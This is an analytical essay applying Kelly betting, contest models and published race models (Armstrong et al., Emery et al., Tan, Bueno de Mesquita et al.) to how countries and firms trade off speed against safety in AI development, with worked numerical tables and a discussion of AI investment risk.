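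Refusing to build AI can be a full stake for one country but a small one for the world if all developers refuse together, because the world would keep what it already has and could change its mind the following year. It would still be exposed to the dangers that AI might have reduced, which another of Alexander's readers thought could exceed the dangers of AI. If AI would remove a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point to the total risk. The delay would still improve the odds of survival if it lowered the risk from AI by more than that.

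### A contest for a fixed prize

A simple calculation shows how far log utility restrains a country that has to compete for a prize. The numbers are only an illustration. Two equal countries each start with wealth of 1. One spends x on the race and the other spends y, and the first wins with probability x/(x + y), a formula that economists often use for contests. The winner receives a prize V, and neither gets its spending back. With log utility, the first country chooses x to maximize

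x/(x + y) × ln(1 − x + V) + y/(x + y) × ln(1 − x).

Spending slightly more raises the chance of winning at the rate y/(x + y)², which equals 1/(4x) when both spend the same. In equilibrium, where neither country gains by changing its spending alone, the benefit of this better chance equals the cost of having less money afterwards:

(1/(4x)) × ln((1 − x + V)/(1 − x)) = ½ × (1/(1 − x + V) + 1/(1 − x)).

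For a prize of 1, countries with log utility spend about 22% of their wealth. Risk-neutral countries would spend V/4, or 25%, so log utility makes little difference. For a prize of 1,000, countries with log utility spend about 81%, while risk-neutral ones spend everything. The table adds other levels of relative risk aversion and compares these shares with the best stake on a coin with fixed odds.

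| Relative risk aversion | Contest, prize of 1 | Contest, prize of 1,000 | Fixed 50-50 bet paying 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| 1/2 | 24% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 (log utility) | 22% | 81% | 50% |
| 2 | 19% | 33% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 15% | 20% | 0.9% |

The Kelly rule stakes half the money on the fixed bet, which has an even chance of winning. Each country in the contest also ends up with an even chance, but it has to spend to stay level with its rival, so a country with log utility spends well over the Kelly stake. A country with a relative risk aversion of 3 spends far less than one with log utility, but still more than twenty times what it would stake on the fixed bet.

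Countries spend more when their reserves are unsafe. If the loser of the contest for 1,000 also loses nine tenths of whatever it held back, countries with log utility spend about 85%, because defeat would leave them with less and spending is their only protection against it. A country that refuses to compete under these rules is certain to end with 0.1, because its rival can win with any positive sum. The reader's claim about refusal is nearly true of this country.

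Most of the spending is wasted because the two sides' efforts cancel out. When both spend 81%, a country with log utility values the contest as much as a guaranteed wealth of about 14. If both halved their spending, each would still win half the time, and the contest would be worth about 24. But if only one country halved its spending, its chance of winning would fall to 33%, and the contest would be worth only about 7 to it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing harder but both end up worse off.

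A country with log utility should accept a secure half of the prize instead of racing unless it is about 90% sure of winning. Its caution has little effect when nobody offers such a deal.

### Paying with everyone's safety

In that contest the countries spend only their own money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams get ahead by neglecting safety. Each team's AI-building capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

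A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to the others, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is better for it than letting a rival win by s × e, so it gains εse/μ. It also adds a risk ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when

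s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if this exceeds 1. When capability hardly matters (μ close to 0), the teams take almost no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability or everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give the following risks of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
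|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The safety that a team gives up, 1 − s, resembles a stake that it can vary continuously. But the added danger falls on everyone, while only the team gets a better chance of winning. How much safety it gives up depends on its enmity, meaning how much it minds losing to a rival. If two teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's, halving the enmity between them cuts the risk of disaster from 50% to zero, even though they fear disaster no more than before.

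In the model, the team with even a tiny advantage is certain to win. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) replaced this assumption with a variable for decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead in performance affects the chance of winning. Under most of the assumptions they tried, more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones, because cutting corners does more to raise a team's chance of winning.

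The same thing happens in the contest for 1,000 if the chance of winning is x^m/(x^m + y^m), where m measures decisiveness. Countries with log utility spend about 67% of their wealth when m is 1/2, 81% when it is 1 and 90% when it is 2. Greater decisiveness also reduces the chance of winning for a country that spends less than its rival. A country that spends half as much wins 33% of the time when m is 1, 20% when m is 2 and 6% when m is 4.

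Emery and colleagues also found that the danger of knowing rivals' capabilities depends on how decisive the race is. Teams compete harder when they learn they are close and relax when they learn they are far apart. Armstrong and colleagues found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge, but this holds only when races are highly decisive.

Emery and colleagues also modeled races in which the losers' AI can cause disasters. This raises the risk, partly because the losers tend to be weaker teams that take fewer safety precautions, and partly because each team can leave safety to the others. So a country that invests modestly and carelessly may have little chance of winning and still endanger everyone.

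### When a larger catastrophe does not deter

One might expect countries to slow down once the possible catastrophe is bad enough. Tan argues that they will not if the catastrophe hits both sides equally. Let π be the probability that an AI is safe, V its value, D the harm to each country from a catastrophe and I the cost of deploying the AI. If the winner takes everything, the country that deploys first expects

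πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the country that comes second expects −(1 − π)D. The catastrophe term is the same for both and drops out of the comparison, so each country prefers to go first whenever πV exceeds I. Deploying has a positive expected value only if πV exceeds I + (1 − π)D. Tan calls the range of values between these two thresholds the "suicide region".

Suppose that π is 85% and I is 1. If D is 10, countries race for any AI worth more than about 1.2, but should want it deployed only if it is worth more than 2.9. If D is 100, the threshold for deployment rises to 18.8, while the threshold for racing stays at about 1.2. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of AI values for which countries race at an expected loss.

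The countries in Tan's model are risk-neutral, but making them more cautious wouldn't change how going first compares with going second. Catastrophe is equally likely either way, so whatever finite utility they assign to it counts equally toward both options.

The result depends on the risk being the same whoever deploys. If waiting makes deployment safer, the size of the catastrophe affects the decision. Suppose that a country which holds back gives its rival time to make the AI 95% safe instead of 85%. Going first then adds 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. With V at 2 and D at 10, the advantage of going first over coming second is 1.7 − 1 − 1, or −0.3, so the country should wait. If the rival would have deployed at 85% anyway, the advantage would have been 0.7.

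Tan acknowledges a related limit in discussing a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. In that model, both countries can stably choose restraint if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. The countries make this choice before a race begins, whereas Tan assumes that the race is under way and the rival is already speeding up. His result applies to countries that no longer expect restraint from each other, and it cannot show that they were right to give up that expectation.

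Mistaken confidence has the opposite effect. If two developers each think their own AI would be safer than the other's, at least one of them is wrong, but in Tan's model the belief still adds D times the perceived difference in safety to each developer's incentive to go first. A developer who thinks its own AI is 85% likely to be safe and its rival's 80% gains an extra incentive of 0.5 when D is 10 and 5 when D is 100, so the developers who fear catastrophe most may race hardest.

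*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed and raises the risk that AGI (artificial general intelligence) brings disaster. Firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though AGI's expected value is negative. Dziuda explains in an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

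This model also casts doubt on treating a firm's budget as its stake. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of disaster reverses at the critical market size. With few competitors, a bigger budget can make development safer because firms spend part of it on safety. The risk depends on how a firm divides its money, and a cut in total spending could fall on safety.

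In both models, commitments and shared gains could slow the race. UChicago Harris reports that if one company can credibly commit to a slower, safer course, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may benefit. Tan calculates what share of the prize the loser would have to receive for countries to wait as long as a planner who counted the harm to both. In the example above, that share is 37.5% if D is 10 and 48% if D is 100. He also considers making the first country post a deposit, which it would forfeit by deploying an uncertified AI. The deposit would have to be twice the harm from the catastrophe, and he concedes that nobody could pay it.

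*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) objects that Tan's remedies need an authority that can coerce states, and that none exists. It proposes a voluntary scheme that funds itself from the race's surplus and uses the money to speed up safety research. The scheme would not need a world government, but countries would still have to trust that their rivals had joined in good faith.

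### Hedging across scenarios

A part of Kelly's work that fits AI policy better is his treatment of a horse race. A bettor who divides all their money among the horses puts a share b on each horse, which has probability p of winning and returns o dollars for every dollar staked. If that horse wins, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by b × o. The expected logarithm is therefore

the sum of p ln b over all horses + the sum of p ln o over all horses.

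The bettor cannot affect the second sum, and the first is highest when each b equals the corresponding p. A bettor who gives a horse a 30% chance therefore puts 30% of the money on it, whatever the odds, and some money is always on the winner.

Countries could divide their preparations for AI in the same way. In a 2026 essay on AI investment, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel considers three scenarios: human-level AI around 2029, human-level AI around 2035, and a plateau not far above current abilities. Suppose a government considers these 30%, 50% and 20% likely, and a dollar spent preparing for one is useless in the others. With log utility, it should split its preparation budget 30-50-20. If a dollar of the right preparation is equally valuable in every scenario, a risk-neutral government would spend the whole budget on the 2035 scenario, and one with a relative risk aversion of 2 would choose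 a split of about 32-42-26.

This rule holds even for a single race if the government has log utility. It also doesn't require a reserve outside the bet, because the hedge leaves the government with something in every scenario. But some preparations, such as better computer security, help in several scenarios and should get more of the budget than the formula gives them. No division of the budget can hedge against extinction, because no investment has value if nobody survives, so the government can only try to make extinction less likely.

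Hedging also works less well against a rival than against chance. A country that moves money out of the race lowers its own chance of winning, whereas a bettor who moves money from one horse to another does not slow the first horse down.

### Fractional Kelly and overconfidence

Half Kelly, which made bad results much rarer in Ziemba and Hausch's simulation, also protects bettors who overestimate their chances. The overconfident psychic, who is right only 60% of the time, loses about 3% a flip in the long run if she stakes half her money. If she halves that stake to a quarter of her money, her wealth grows by about 1.9% a flip. For someone with log utility, a single flip is equivalent to a certain loss of about 3% at the larger stake and a certain gain of about 1.9% at the smaller one.

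Uncertainty about the odds is not by itself a reason to stake less on a single bet. Suppose the psychic thinks her chance of being right is equally likely to be 60% or 90%. Her overall chance of winning one flip is then 75%, so her best stake is the same as if she knew the chance was 75%, whatever her utility function.

Over many flips the uncertainty can matter, because a low success rate would hurt her on every flip. If she has a relative risk aversion of 2 and must choose one stake fraction for a very long series, she should reduce it from 27% toward 10%, the right stake for a 60% chance. This reason for caution does not apply to a single AI race, so a government should discount its estimates only if it thinks they are too optimistic on average.

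A government has good reason to think its estimate of a project's prospects is too high. Officials hear about the project from people who want to build it, and Tan's two developers each think they are the safer one, so at least one must be wrong. But a government that corrects its estimate should apply the lower number to the whole decision, including whether to race at all. Halving its spending and racing anyway would be the wrong correction, because spending less would also reduce its chance of winning.

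### Kelly and AI capital spending

Goertzel's essay responds to Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, who accused the United States of going "Full Kelly" on generative AI. Marcus's example was Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, which by Goertzel's account had borrowed heavily to invest in AI infrastructure and shrank from $45 billion to about $10 billion within days in July 2026. Goertzel agrees that the bet was too big, even if AI turns out as Aschenbrenner expects. A 25% fall in prices wipes out a fund whose positions are worth four times its own capital, however well the investments do later.

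Both writers use "Full Kelly" loosely to mean betting as much as possible, which the Kelly rule forbids. Still, the rule suits AI finance much better than it suits a decisive race, because companies have to refinance their debts repeatedly, investors choose how much to put in, and money outside the industry can survive a crash.

That outside money is a smaller reserve than it looks. Goertzel notes that chipmakers invest in laboratories that buy their chips through cloud companies, so the fortunes of dozens of firms depend on nearly the same event. An investor who puts 10% of their wealth into each of five such firms has in effect staked 50% on one outcome. Banks and pension funds are also exposed to that outcome.

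Goertzel thinks telling the United States to bet less will not work, because if it cuts its stake while China does not, it will survive a financial crash but lose the strategic contest. The countries in the contest for 1,000 are in this position. But he goes too far in saying that evenly matched rivals will together spend nearly the full value of the prize. Risk-neutral countries with enough money together spend half that value when a country's chance of winning is x/(x + y). They spend the full value only in a more decisive contest, with m equal to 2.

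As an alternative, he proposes running AI on a decentralized network funded by tokens instead of debt, and he calls this a fractional-Kelly position. He is building such a network and admits his bias. A network without debts would shrink in a slump instead of defaulting. This limits financial losses but offers no protection if the AI it runs gets out of control. He also argues that neither country could win by outspending the other if a network that no state can own took the lead. This would reduce the prize they are competing for. In the contest with log utility, cutting the prize from 1,000 to 1 lowers each country's spending from 81% of its wealth to 22%.
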